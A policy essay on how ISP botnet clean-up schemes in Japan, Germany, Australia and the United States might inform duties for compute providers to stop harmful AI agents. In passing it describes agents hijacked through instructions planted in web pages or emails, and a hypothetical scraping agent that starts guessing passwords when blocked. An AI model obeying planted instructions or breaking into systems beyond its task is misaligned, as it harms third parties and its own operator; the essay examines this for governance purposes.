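# What ISP botnet clean-up teaches about obliging compute providers to quarantine harmful AI agents

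## Botnets, internet providers and AI agents

A botnet is a network of internet-connected devices, called bots, that an outsider controls remotely through malicious software (malware) on each one. Most bots belong to ordinary households and businesses. From the mid-2000s, several countries, including Japan, Germany, Australia and the United States, enlisted internet service providers (ISPs) to find infected devices and warn their owners. Some ISPs also quarantined customers, which meant restricting their connections until the malware was gone.

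AI agents raise a related problem. An agent is software that acts over many steps with little human direction, usually on rented machines, and it can harm people who have no dealings with whoever started it. The company that rents out the machine may be able to stop the agent. The question of whether the law should require it to do so is new, but the ISPs' experience offers some evidence.

### How a device becomes a bot

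In 2010 the usual route of infection was a web page. Clayton (2010), in *Might Governments Clean-up Malware?*, described two versions. In one, the visitor installs what looks like a missing video component. In the other, the page silently downloads code that exploits a flaw in the browser or media player. Even a careful owner with an up-to-date computer could pick up malware from a reputable site that criminals had recently broken into. Weak passwords and unpatched software are other ways in, according to Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan (2012), in *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks*, the internet engineering community's guidance for ISPs. (They use "bot" for the malicious program; here it means the device.)

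Many of today's bots are cheap household gadgets, and some leave the factory with malware already on them. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes (Krebs 2026, *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*). Google concluded that the Chinese manufacturer was responsible, because the malware loaded when the buyer first switched the box on. Careful browsing would not have protected these owners. Restoring the factory settings may not remove such malware, according to the FBI's March 2026 public notice, *Evading Residential Proxy Networks*.

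Once malware is installed, the device waits for instructions. Early botnets often received them through a single chat server, and defenders who found the server could disable the network. Later designers made bots pass instructions to one another, so that the network did not depend on any single server. Sality, a Russia-based peer-to-peer botnet, ran for 23 years before authorities and security experts brought it down (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*). A takedown of this kind generally cuts the link between the controller and the devices but leaves the malware in place, so somebody still has to reach the devices' owners.

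### What botnets do, and why owners miss it

Botnets were classically used to send spam, and they sent roughly 80 to 90 per cent of it in the second half of the 2000s, according to estimates collected in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010). They have also long been used for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of devices send traffic to one target until it can no longer serve its real visitors. These attacks have grown much larger. Four botnets that American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted in March 2026 had taken over more than three million devices, including video recorders, webcams and home routers. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*.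 Their operators also sold access to other criminals, some of whom demanded extortion payments from their targets.

Residential proxy services are a less conspicuous business. They route customers' traffic through other people's home connections, so that it appears to come from an ordinary household. In an example from the FBI, a thief who has stolen a bank customer's login details obtains an IP address in the customer's city, so that the bank is less likely to flag the login as suspicious. The login can then be traced to the owner of the device that relayed it, who may look like the culprit.

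The owner often sees nothing wrong, because the TV box still plays films. In *Economics of Malware*, a working paper for the OECD, van Eeten and Bauer (2008) found that malware writers have deliberately kept the effect on the infected machine small and aimed their attacks elsewhere. Clayton adds that malware often blocks antivirus updates, which leaves the owner with a false sense of security.

A machine that is open to spam software is equally open to software that records passwords, so van Eeten and Bauer argue that owners have a strong reason to secure their machines but fail to see it. A clear warning could be enough to make many owners act if they are merely uninformed, but someone will have to apply pressure if they know the risk and do not care.

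### The externality

In economics, an externality is a cost that one party's decision imposes on others who had no say in it. The owner of an infected computer saves an evening's work or a repair bill by leaving the bot running, while the website under attack and everyone who has to filter the spam bear the cost.

Van Eeten and Bauer, who interviewed 57 professionals in six countries in 2007, contrast this with online banking, where many banks said they repaid customers who lost money to fraud. These banks bore a cost created by their customers' poor security, but they could reduce it by tightening their own systems. Infected home computers are harder to deal with because much of the damage falls on people who have no influence over the machine or its owner.

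The ISP does have such influence, which is the whole reason for involving it. A victim can see the numerical internet address an attack comes from, but only the ISP's private records link a household's address to a name, as Clayton points out. The ISP also controls the household's connection. The industry is also concentrated. Van Eeten and colleagues logged about 138 million addresses that connected to a spam trap (an email domain set up to attract spam) between 2005 and 2008, and 50 ISPs accounted for more than half of them. A government that could persuade a few dozen companies to act would reach a large share of the problem.

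None of this means the ISP is to blame. Van Eeten and colleagues write that ISPs "are not the source of the externality" and stress that being able to reduce a harm does not by itself create a duty to do so. A 2008 proposal cited in the same paper goes further and would make ISPs, instead of the computers' owners, liable for infected machines, with fixed damages for ISPs that respond slowly to removal requests.

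Every ISP that Van Eeten and Bauer interviewed already filtered or suspended some connections, although no regulation required it. In 2007 a UK House of Lords committee stated that ISPs had no incentive to disconnect infected machines, and had a reason not to, since disconnected customers call the helpline and take up staff time. Van Eeten and Bauer reject this as too strong. Several interviewees named customer calls as the main security-related cost, and infected machines increase the number of calls. Blacklisting, in which mail systems refuse messages from addresses with a record of abuse, gave ISPs another reason to act. One medium-sized ISP found its outgoing mail servers on a blacklist after spammers had opened more than a thousand accounts with it. It received some 30,000 customer calls as a result, and then spent millions on equipment to monitor its network.

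ISPs are under real but uneven pressure to deal with infected customers. A security expert told van Eeten and Bauer that a blacklist entry for one customer's address has "exactly zero impact on the ISP"; the ISP suffers only when entries accumulate or its own servers are listed. One large ISP with over four million customers was contacting about 1,000 of them a month. Van Eeten and colleagues calculate that even if only one per cent of its customers had an infected machine, it would have had 40,000 to contact. The interviewees probably worked for the more conscientious ISPs, since an ISP with a poor record has less reason to talk to researchers. ISPs will deal with infections that hurt them, but a large number of infections do not, so the evidence supports neither the Lords' view nor a policy of leaving matters to the market.

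### Infection as a public-health problem

In October 2010 Scott Charney, who then led Microsoft's work on trustworthy computing, argued that an unprotected computer puts others at risk, just as a person who skips a vaccination does. Health authorities identify and track disease and quarantine people where necessary. He suggested that governments, industry and internet access providers could similarly check a device's health before allowing it unrestricted access to the internet. He named Japan's Cyber Clean Center, a national clean-up scheme, as a model to build on.

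Under this plan, ISPs would both quarantine infected machines and clean them up. The following month, the security specialist Bruce Schneier responded in *The Plan to Quarantine Infected Computers* (2010), where he called quarantine great in theory but warned of all sorts of complicating factors. At a conference in 2011, Charney said he no longer thought ISPs should have to quarantine infected machines, because of concerns about privacy, safety and emergencies (Dark Reading, 2011). He drew a comparison with a locked mobile phone, which still allows an emergency call. Instead of quarantine, he suggested, a computer might carry a certificate of good health that its owner could present when banking online.

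The medical comparison has a further weakness. Doctors quarantine patients mainly to stop them infecting others, but a computer that catches malware from a web page, or leaves the factory with it, does not necessarily pass it on. Some malware does still spread between devices. Krebs recounts how the Kimwolf botnet used weaknesses in proxy services to reach other Android devices on the same home networks, and took over millions of TV boxes almost overnight. In most cases, though, quarantining a bot protects its targets more than it protects neighbouring devices, so pollution control might be the better analogy.

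The comparison does get the attitude to the owner right. Quarantine does not punish owners or assume they are guilty, and it ends when the cause of harm is gone. This is a useful starting point for machines whose owners are themselves victims, but a less certain one for AI agents, whose owners may not be.

### AI agents and their operators

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, with little human direction. Its core is a model, a trained system that produces text or computer code. An ordinary program carries out the action the model has chosen, such as opening a web page or running a command, and returns the result so that the model can choose the next one. The operator is the person or company that runs the agent and holds the account it runs on. A harmful agent is one that is damaging third parties, whatever the reason.

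What to do depends a good deal on the reason. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. The first two categories fit individual agents well enough, but experience with botnets suggests treating agents taken over by an outsider as a separate case.

An operator may misuse an agent on purpose, for instance to break into other companies' systems or commit fraud. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. Such an operator resembles the person controlling a botnet rather than the owner of an infected computer, so a warning would give them time to move elsewhere.

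An outsider may instead hijack an agent that someone runs for a legitimate purpose. The attacker might steal the operator's password, or plant instructions in a web page or email so that the agent treats them as part of its task. Such an agent closely resembles a bot in a botnet, because its operator is a victim who may not have noticed anything and will usually want to help once somebody explains the problem.

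Finally, an agent may act against its operator's wishes without any attacker involved. Suppose a company tells an agent to collect prices from competitors' websites, and the agent starts guessing passwords when its access is blocked. The operator did not intend this, but chose to run the agent and decided what it could reach. Remediation, meaning removal of the cause of harm, is also less straightforward because there is no malware to delete. The operator has to change the instructions, the permissions or the model, and may not know which of them caused the problem.

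An outside observer may not be able to tell these cases apart. A flood of login attempts looks much the same to its victim whether the operator ordered it, a hijacker did or nobody did. A provider that receives a complaint may therefore have to decide whether to stop the agent without yet knowing what its operator intended.

### Who supplies the computing

A home computer usually reaches the internet through one ISP. An agent can depend on several suppliers at once, each with a different customer.

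| Supplier | What it provides | Its usual customer |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre owner | Building, power, cooling and network connections | Cloud or GPU rental company, or a large AI firm |
| Cloud or GPU rental company | Machines by the hour, including the specialised chips (GPUs) that run AI models | Model host, agent platform or operator |
| Model host | Answers from a ready-made model, through a programming interface | Agent platform or operator |
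| Agent platform | The program around the model, with tools and scheduling | Operator |

An operator who signs up to an agent platform may never deal with the other three suppliers. At each step, the platform sends a request to the model host through a programming interface, a channel that lets one program send requests to another, and the host's model replies with the next action. Both companies may rent their machines from a cloud company, whose machines may be in a building owned by someone else. An operator with more technical skill can skip the platform and the model host by renting a machine directly and running a freely downloadable model on it. An operator who owns suitable hardware doesn't need to rent anything.

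These roles often overlap. The largest cloud companies own data centres, rent out machines and have close ties to AI developers, or are developers themselves. Here, "compute provider" means a company that rents out the machines on which agents or their models run, whatever else it does. Model hosts and agent platforms are named separately because a duty that suits one of these businesses may not suit another.

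Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for giving compute providers a public role in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They describe providers as intermediaries between AI firms and regulators, and propose that they secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, enforce rules by limiting access. One of their examples of enforcement is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. They also point out that banks and airlines already check and refuse customers on the state's behalf.

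However, their argument does not transfer directly to harmful agents. Heim and colleagues are concerned with the most advanced AI systems and with workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more, so few customers come under scrutiny. They also exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. A harmful agent may need only a small rented machine and a subscription to one of those services, in which case looking for unusually large customers would not find it.

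### The two positions compared

ISPs and compute providers both sell a general-purpose service to customers who are mostly harmless. Neither writes the malware or gives the agent its task. Both have billing records that can help identify a person, and both can cut off the service.

The two cases also differ. An ISP's records identify the subscriber, while a compute provider's may identify only an agent platform, which in turn knows who the operator is. Cutting off a household's connection stops the attack from that house, but an operator may be able to restart a stopped agent with another provider. The operator may also be the offender, whereas the owner of an infected computer is nearly always a victim. Suspension, which stops an agent reversibly and preserves its work and data, could also interrupt a business that relies on the agent, much as quarantine can leave a household without a service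 it needs in an emergency.

Does the ISP's position resemble the compute provider's closely enough for its record to guide the law?

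## How Japan, Germany, Australia and the United States enlisted internet providers

Between 2005 and 2012, Japan, Germany, Australia and the United States set up roughly similar schemes. Someone detects an infected machine, the ISP identifies the customer and warns them, and the customer gets help removing the malware. All four countries let ISPs choose whether to join. Japan and Germany later added legislation, while Australia and the United States left the matter to industry.

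### Japan: the Cyber Clean Center

Japan's communications and economy ministries started the Cyber Clean Center in fiscal 2006. They wanted to bring the number of infected computers as close to zero as possible, according to a case study in the guidelines for ISP codes of practice from APEC (2012), the forum of Asia-Pacific economies. Its participants were the telecoms industry's body for sharing security information, Japan's computer emergency response team and a government agency that promotes information technology.

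Three groups did the work. The first ran the warning system and the honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract malware for study. The second analyzed the captured malware and worked with software developers on a removal tool, the CCC Cleaner. The third gave samples to antivirus companies so that their products could remove new malware before it spread.

ISPs contacted the customers, normally by email, and some also sent a letter to get a better response. The message directed customers to the centre's website to download the Cleaner, which the antivirus company Trend Micro had helped to develop. By early 2010 the scheme had 76 ISPs, which covered about 90 per cent of Japan's internet users, the centre told Krebs on Security (2010).

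The centre sent warnings only about malware that the Cleaner could remove, so customers who followed the instructions could expect them to work. This matters when a warning is unexpected and looks much like a scam. Owners of machines with other malware presumably received no warning.

Customers who ignored the warning faced no set consequence. The centre sent another if it detected a further infection, and each ISP decided what else to do and when. About three in ten recipients downloaded the tool. Joining was optional for ISPs too, but the scheme gave them a ready-made service to offer customers for free. The police were little involved. The centre described its job as contacting people with infected machines and raising awareness, and contrasted this with foreign efforts to catch criminals.

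The project ended in 2011. Its successor, ACTIVE, began in 2013 and also warned people who were about to visit websites known to spread malware.

### Japan: NOTICE and the power to log in

In October 2016 a botnet built with the Mirai malware made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for some users. Mirai infects poorly secured Internet of Things (IoT) devices, such as household and office routers and cameras. The attack was one of the events that led Japan to change its law, according to *The Achievements of the NOTICE Project over the Past Five Years* (Eto and Kasama, 2025). The government decided to look for devices that attackers could easily take over and warn their owners before that happened.

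The surest way to find out whether a device has a weak password is to try logging in with one. Doing this to a stranger's device is normally an offence in Japan under a 1999 law against unauthorised access, so the government needed new legislation. In May 2018 parliament amended the act that governs the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research body. According to NICT, the amendment took effect on 1 November 2018 and added the search for vulnerable devices to the institute's duties for five years. *NOTICEの実施状況及び実施計画の変更について* (2020), a progress report by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, explains that NICT must also draw up a plan for the logins and have the minister approve it.

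Some of the foreign press described this as state hacking, as in ITPro's *Japan law will allow government to hack civilian IoT devices*. That is a fair description of the technique, but NICT's logins differ from an attacker's because a statute authorises them, they follow an approved plan, and NICT uses the results differently.

The programme, called NOTICE (National Operation Towards IoT Clean Environment), started its survey on 20 February 2019. Eto and Kasama set out the steps:

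1. NICT sends a short message to the internet addresses of participating ISPs and notes which ones respond.
2. It examines each response to identify the device, where possible, and to see whether it asks for a username and password.
3. If so, NICT tries about 600 combinations that are easy to guess. The ministry's examples of passwords include "admin1234" and a row of eight identical letters.
4. If a combination works, NICT records the address and the time, and passes them to the ISP.
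5. The ISP identifies the customer and sends a warning.

Since June 2019 NOTICE has also covered devices that are already infected, which NICT detects from the traffic they send to unused internet addresses. The customer gets advice on securing the device, and the programme runs a support centre. The programme does not penalise owners who do nothing, but NICT repeats most of its surveys about once a month, so a device that stays insecure is likely to be detected again.

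ISPs can still choose not to join, which matters more than it did under the Cyber Clean Center because NICT searches only the addresses of ISPs that have joined. An ISP that declines keeps all its customers out of the survey, even those who would have welcomed a warning.

The power to log in would have lapsed in March 2024, but parliament removed the time limit in December 2023. It also widened the survey to cover infected devices and devices with flaws in their firmware, the software built into a device. The legislation, Act No. 87 of 2023 (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *New “NOTICE” Launched to Promote Security Improvement for IoT Devices*, 2024), took effect on 1 April 2024 (Japanese Law Translation, *Outline of the Act Partially Amending the Act on the National Institute*). The firmware survey is less intrusive than the password survey because NICT works out a device's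 model from its ordinary responses and looks it up in a database of known flaws, without testing the flaws on the device.

By October 2023 ISPs had received 117,887 notifications about weak passwords since the 2019 fiscal year, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. This total includes repeat notifications, so the number of devices was smaller. For April 2025, Eto (2025), in *IoT 機器調査から見える技術基準適合機器のセキュリティ対応状況*, a presentation to a government committee, gives these results from a survey of 125 million addresses:

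| Problem found | Addresses |
|---|---|
| Password easy to guess | 14,667 |
| Serious firmware flaw | 4,119 |
| Open to misuse for amplifying attacks on others | 15,783 |
| Already infected with Mirai | up to 1,011 a day |

About one address in 8,500 had a device with a weak password. The share is small, but attackers run the same search, and such a device can stay online for years.

NOTICE had 96 participating ISPs in December 2025, up from 82 two years earlier, and ten device manufacturers had also joined (Takashima, 2026, *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか*). *NOTICE説明会* (2026), from the industry body ICT-ISAC, invited more ISPs to an information session in July 2026. It says that NOTICE used to consist mainly of warnings from ISPs, but since the 2023 amendment has also worked to educate users and persuade manufacturers to act.

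Two things help explain the change. ISPs told NICT that warnings to individuals are hard to deliver and that they cannot send one about a device that has no fix. NICT also found that the right company can sometimes fix the problem without involving the device's owner. During a trial survey in March 2022, it logged in to more than 4,000 apparently identical devices on one ISP's network. They turned out to be modems that the ISP had supplied and still managed. The ISP asked the manufacturer for corrected firmware and had installed it by early May.

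Japan has also regulated the devices. Technical standards revised in 2019 require routers, cameras and similar equipment to have access controls, updatable software, and either a prompt to change the initial password or a different initial password for each device. Takashima reports that fewer than 10 per cent of the devices with weak passwords went on sale after the standards took effect, and presents this as proof that the standards work. The figure is encouraging, but it isn't proof, because it doesn't account for how many devices of each age are in use. Of the 57 newer models that NICT had found by January 2025, 45 had been certified as meeting the standards. Some of them let the buyer put off changing the password.

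### Germany: from an advice centre to binding orders

The German scheme began in 2010 as an advice centre called Botfrei ("bot-free"). The internet industry association eco ran it with federal funding and technical help from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The Australian Government's *icode Review* (2013) also describes the German effort as led by the private sector with federal support.

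The participating ISPs detected infected machines and contacted the customers. They referred them to Botfrei's website, which offered instructions and free removal software, and customers who needed more help could call a helpline. This went further than the Japanese scheme, which relied mainly on its website and removal tool. It also suited ISPs, because they could refer worried customers to a helpline run by someone else. The scheme set no common penalty for customers who did nothing. ISPs joined voluntarily by signing a code of conduct.

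After the initial federal funding ended, eco kept the service going. It also led a European Union pilot project that extended the approach to other countries, but legislation brought the more important change.

Since 2015, German law has required telecoms providers, including ISPs, to tell a customer when they learn that the customer's equipment is causing disruption, provided they already know who the customer is. Where feasible and reasonable, they must also point the customer to tools for finding and removing the cause. Since 2017, the law has also allowed providers to restrict, redirect or block a customer's connection if this is necessary and the customer does not fix the problem promptly.

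Since 2021, when the BSI sees a specific and serious danger, it has been able to order providers with more than 100,000 customers to take such measures, or to send commands that remove a particular piece of malware from infected devices. It can also order them to redirect traffic to a server of its choice. It used this last power in December 2024 against BADBOX, malware preinstalled on digital picture frames and media players. ISPs redirected the traffic of up to 30,000 devices to a sinkhole, a server run by defenders that receives traffic addressed to the bots' controller. This cut the devices off from the criminals even if their owners never read a warning, although the malware stayed on the devices.

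Japan's law gave a state institute new powers to find weak devices but let ISPs choose whether to take part, while Germany's law placed duties on the ISPs themselves. The threshold of 100,000 customers for BSI orders also addresses the problem of what to do about small providers, which dominated the debate in Australia.

### Australia: the regulator's reports and the icode

In Australia, the telecoms regulator told ISPs where the infected machines were, and an industry code set out what ISPs should do about them.

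Australia's communications regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), began piloting the Australian Internet Security Initiative (AISI) with six ISPs in 2005 and received government funding to expand it in 2007. ACMA collected data from various sources on computers that were behaving like bots, and sent each participating ISP a daily list of the affected IP addresses on its network. According to APEC, each entry gave the address, the time and the type of infection. From this, the ISP could work out which customer had been using the address. By 2013 the AISI had 132 members, including universities.

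Australia's code grew out of a 2008 government review of internet security, which recommended that ISPs and the government agree on minimum expectations. The Internet Industry Association wrote the code with the government and launched it in June 2010. It became known as the icode and took effect that December. By April 2013, its 34 signatories served about 90 per cent of the country's home internet users.

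An ISP could comply with the code quite easily. The code listed measures under four headings (education, detection, action and reporting), and a signatory had to carry out at least one under each. Subscribing to ACMA's free daily reports was enough for detection. For action, an ISP could email or phone the customer, reset the customer's password so that they had to call the helpdesk, restrict outgoing mail, slow the connection or temporarily quarantine the customer. An ISP that only emailed infected customers complied as fully as one that quarantined them until they had cleaned up their machines.

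Customers got advice from their ISP and from a government website. Each ISP decided what to do about customers who did nothing, because the code set no trigger for contacting a customer and no deadline. About a third of the ISPs that ACMA interviewed acted only on a separate list of repeated sightings, and that list missed most infections.

Nobody checked compliance closely either. Signatories were supposed to report their actions to the Internet Industry Association from time to time, or publish them, but ISPs told the Australian Government that this was not happening. Compliant ISPs could display a trustmark meant to attract customers, but only 3 per cent of surveyed customers had heard of the icode, so the trustmark can't have been worth much commercially.

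### Should the Australian code have been mandatory?

In June 2010 Australia's House of Representatives Standing Committee on Communications, reporting on its inquiry into cybercrime, called for a mandatory code registered with ACMA. It argued that registration would fit existing law and policy, make practice more consistent across the industry, and allow ACMA to order an ISP to comply as a last resort.

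The Internet Industry Association replied that a voluntary code would be more flexible, easier to comply with and less burdensome. The industry also argued that it could adapt its own code more quickly as threats changed. Much of the concern was about small ISPs, which might not have the staff or money to follow detailed rules. The government accepted that a voluntary code was more likely to win the industry's support.

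When the Australian government reviewed the icode in 2013, it considered again whether to make the code mandatory. ISPs repeated that many small providers would struggle with a mandatory code, but ACMA's research suggested that some smaller ISPs were responding more actively to its reports than some large ones. This weakens the argument about size but doesn't refute it, because the small ISPs that volunteered may have been unusually capable. The government also pointed out that few, if any, other countries had imposed strict rules on how ISPs should respond to infected customers. Its general policy also favoured self-regulation.

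The government concluded that a stricter approach would be premature because it lacked the data to tell whether the icode was working, or whether a mandatory code would do better. The icode did not require ISPs to report how many infected machines they found, how many customers they contacted, how many responded or how long the clean-up took. To help fill the gap, the review commissioned a survey of 44 ISPs, of which 12 replied. Many of the others felt they had already given their views in meetings.

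The lack of evidence about the code's results became the reason for leaving it unchanged, which is uncomfortable reasoning because that lack was itself a failure of the code. Neither the committee nor the industry could show whether the voluntary approach had worked. Even a voluntary scheme should therefore oblige its members to keep count of its results from the first day.

The government tried to fix this. Its nine recommendations included regular reporting with numbers, clear triggers for contacting a customer, a reasonable time limit for doing so and more help for customers with repeated infections. A working group of industry, consumer and government representatives would review the code about every 18 months and could reconsider whether to make it mandatory.

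Australia's code remained voluntary. In 2014 another industry body, Communications Alliance, absorbed the Internet Industry Association and took over the code. In 2017 the regulator's reporting service moved to CERT Australia, the government's computer emergency response team.

### United States: a code with few requirements

The American code came from the Communications Security, Reliability and Interoperability Council (CSRIC), which the telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), set up in 2009 to advise it. Its members came from companies, public safety agencies and non-profit groups. In December 2010 the council published 24 best practices for dealing with bots. Half were about preventing infections and only two about notifying customers. The council said the practices should not be mandatory because they would not suit every network.

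A later working group wrote a voluntary code for ISPs. Its chairman was Michael O'Reirdan, who led an industry group against messaging abuse and co-wrote the internet engineering community's guidance on bots. The vice-chairman came from the Department of Homeland Security. AT&T, Comcast, Verizon and Time Warner Cable all had people in the group, so several of the largest ISPs helped write the code they would later be invited to adopt. The group studied the Australian code and heard a presentation on the Cyber Clean Center before it finished the text in March 2012.

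CSRIC's *U.S. Anti-Bot Code of Conduct (ABCs) for Internet Service Providers (ISPs)* (2012) calls for at least one activity in each of five areas: education, detection, notification, remediation and collaboration with other ISPs. It is less demanding than the Australian formula, which is similar but has one fewer area. An ISP can satisfy the detection and notification requirements by enabling customers to check their own machines, and the remediation requirement by providing information on removing malware. A web page with a self-test and links to that information could therefore cover three of the five areas without the ISP ever looking for bots or contacting the owners of infected machines.

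The code also states that end-users are ultimately responsible for cleaning up their devices. An ISP may offer removal tools but should not require anyone to use them, and customers should be able to leave the process without running any. The working group recognised that some ISPs could not afford to help customers individually, and suggested that these ISPs refer customers to professional repair services.

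To join, an ISP could notify an organisation of its choice or announce its participation on its own website. When the code launched in 2012, its supporters expected it to cover 51 per cent of American broadband households, according to figures the Australian Government quotes. That is well below the roughly 90 per cent covered in Japan and Australia. The 51 per cent figure is also only a forecast of how many households had an ISP that would sign, not of how many would get a warning if their computer was infected.

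Some ISPs did much more than the code required. Comcast had announced its Constant Guard service in October 2009, more than two years before the code. According to APEC, the company looked for traffic between its customers' computers and known botnet control servers, emailed the affected customers and then showed an alert in their web browser. The alert led to instructions and free antivirus software. For companies like Comcast, the code mostly put existing practice into writing. It may have been more useful to ISPs that had not yet started, but they could join by doing very little.

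The working group left open who would run the code in the long term, and promised further reports on barriers to participation and on measuring results. The FCC never turned the code into a binding rule.

### The schemes side by side

| | Cyber Clean Center, Japan | NOTICE, Japan | Botfrei, Germany | AISI and icode, Australia | Anti-Bot Code, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2006 | 2019 | 2010 | 2005 and 2010 | 2012 |
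| Started by | Two ministries | Communications ministry, under a new law | Industry association, with federal support | Regulator; industry association with government | FCC advisory council |
| Who detects | The centre | State research institute | ISPs | Regulator, and ISPs if they wish | ISPs, third parties or customers themselves |
| Who contacts the customer | ISP | ISP | ISP | ISP | ISP, or nobody if customers can check for themselves |
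| Help offered | Website and removal tool | Advice and support centre | Website, removal tools and helpline | Advice from ISP and government website | At least information or links |
| If the customer does nothing | Further warning if detected again; otherwise up to the ISP | No penalty; device may reappear in the next survey | Originally up to the ISP | Up to the ISP | Up to the ISP, which should not insist on removal tools |
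| Must ISPs join? | No | No | No, but the law has required warnings since 2015 | No | No |
| What became of it | Ended in 2011; ACTIVE followed | Permanent since 2024, with a wider remit | Extended to other countries; later laws added duties and orders | Stayed voluntary; both parts moved to other bodies | Never became binding |

The OECD's *Proactive Policy Measures by Internet Service Providers against Botnets* compared schemes in seven countries in which ISPs notify customers of infections. According to the Australian Government's summary, none of the countries had made joining compulsory.

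In South Korea, one of the seven, a government department coordinated the ISPs' work, as in Japan and Australia. Finland, which was not among the seven, has used an automated service called Autoreporter since 2006. Its national computer emergency response team runs the service, which sends network operators reports of malware on their networks. In the Netherlands, the telecoms regulator encouraged ISPs to form their own alliance, whose members came to represent over 90 per cent of the market. They promised to notify customers, share information and isolate infected computers. The promise to isolate went further than the Australian or American code required, but the Dutch agreement had no way to check that ISPs kept it.

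## How an infected machine is found and traced to a customer

A home laptop can be infected with Conficker, a worm that began spreading through a flaw in Windows in November 2008, without its owner noticing. Before the ISP can warn the owner, someone has to detect the infection and tell the right ISP which internet address the laptop was using, and when. The ISP then has to look up the account and decide whether to act. At every stage, some infections go no further.

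### The first sighting

Every day, Conficker bots used an algorithm to generate 250 new domain names and tried to reach those domains for instructions. The attackers needed to register only one of them to regain contact. Defenders worked out the algorithm, took control of the domains and pointed them at a sinkhole, a server that logged the address of each infected machine that connected and the time. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed more than five years of these logs, which contained 223 million different addresses for 2009 alone.

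A sinkhole log is good evidence of infection because uninfected machines rarely have a reason to contact a sinkholed domain. *Botnets* (Plohmann, Gerhards-Padilla and Leder, 2011), a study for the EU's network security agency, therefore describes the false-positive rate as low. But a sinkhole detects only bots whose controller's domains or addresses the defenders have taken over, and a firewall that blocks outgoing connections can keep even those bots from reaching it.

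Defenders also use spam traps and honeypots. A spam trap is an email address that nobody uses for real correspondence, so any machine that writes to it is probably sending spam. It will miss a bot that only steals passwords. A honeypot records only the machines that attack it. In one experiment that Plohmann and colleagues describe, researchers watched 2,540 unused or decoy IP addresses for a year and counted 63,851 IP addresses taking part in botnet scans. Estimating a total for the whole internet from such a count involves a lot of guesswork.

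Different sources also tend to catch different machines. Asghari and colleagues cite a comparison of 85 blacklists in which most entries appeared on only one list, and independent lists typically shared less than one per cent of their entries. An ISP that relies on a single source will therefore miss many infected machines.

### From the feed to the account

An abuse feed collects these sightings and sends them to the ISPs responsible for the addresses. The daily reports from the Australian regulator, ACMA, combined data from its own honeypots and spam traps with data from outside groups, including the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks botnets. Some suppliers insisted on confidentiality (*Protecting the Integrity of the Internet*, a chapter of the House of Representatives Standing Committee on Communications' 2010 cybercrime report). ACMA's feed later drew on 17 private-sector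 organisations, including Microsoft (iTnews' *ACMA creates self-service portal for malware diagnosis*).

ACMA converted the data to a common format. It told the committee that it discarded sightings more than 24 hours old because a customer who checks a computer soon after a sighting is more likely to find the malware still there (ACMA, 2009).

An ISP identifies the customer from its own logs, which record which account had each IP address and when. If the report on the laptop gives an address and a time of 9.14 on Tuesday evening, the ISP can look up whose connection was using that address then. Without the time, the report would be of little use, since by Wednesday the address might belong to another household. ISPs typically kept these logs for a few weeks or months, according to the Australian Government, so if a report arrives too late, the ISP can no longer trace it to a customer.

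### Why ISPs relied on outside reports

Third-party reports are the main source of information for ISPs' abuse desks, the teams that handle complaints about customers' machines, according to Plohmann and colleagues. ISPs can also look for bots themselves, since they carry all of their customers' traffic. Some did, including Comcast, and ACMA believed that several Australian ISPs found a significant number of infections themselves.

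The alternative was packet inspection, which compares the contents of traffic with patterns typical of malware. In 2011 no known central system could do this in real time for everything crossing an ISP's network. Inspecting only a sample would miss malicious traffic, and encryption could hide it. Inspection also produced a noticeable number of false alarms.

EU privacy rules also limited what providers could store and process about their customers' communications, although member states could make exceptions for purposes such as investigating crime. Plohmann and colleagues left open whether an ISP could legally inspect packets to find bots, which they considered a complex question.

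Outside reports avoid most of this intrusion. The sinkhole records only connections to itself, and the ISP can look up one entry in its log without examining the customer's other online activity. But an address and a time can together identify a person, and in 2011 Sweden and Switzerland treated internet addresses as personal data, while Ireland did not. A sinkhole may also receive stolen passwords and card numbers that malware sends out for its controller, which leaves the defenders holding the victims' data.

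ISPs can monitor their own networks less intrusively by analysing flow records. These show which addresses exchanged data, when and how much, but not the contents. They can reveal a device suddenly sending a flood of traffic to one website, but they also reveal some information about which services a household uses.

In May 2026 an attack that came largely from hacked devices in Australian homes took the web host VentraIP offline for most of a day. For *Nobody's job*, IDM then asked several public bodies whether anyone in the network supply chain had a duty to detect or act on such traffic, and none identified such a duty. NBN Co, which runs the national wholesale network, said it did not inspect packets and could not see such attacks. Vijay Sivaraman, a telecommunications professor, told IDM that retail ISPs were better placed to act and could use flow records to do so. Sixteen years after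 the parliamentary committee's report, Australian ISPs still had no obligation to look for traffic from infected devices.

### Where the chain breaks

#### Addresses change

How long a customer keeps an IP address depends on the ISP. Asghari and colleagues reported in 2015 that addresses in Germany typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months. An infected laptop that was on every day for a week could therefore appear in a sinkhole's log under about seven addresses in Germany and one in the Netherlands.

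The German ISP can still trace all seven sightings to the same account if it has kept its log. Anyone outside the ISP sees what could be seven infected machines, which makes it hard for them to count infections or notice that one customer has had the same problem for weeks.

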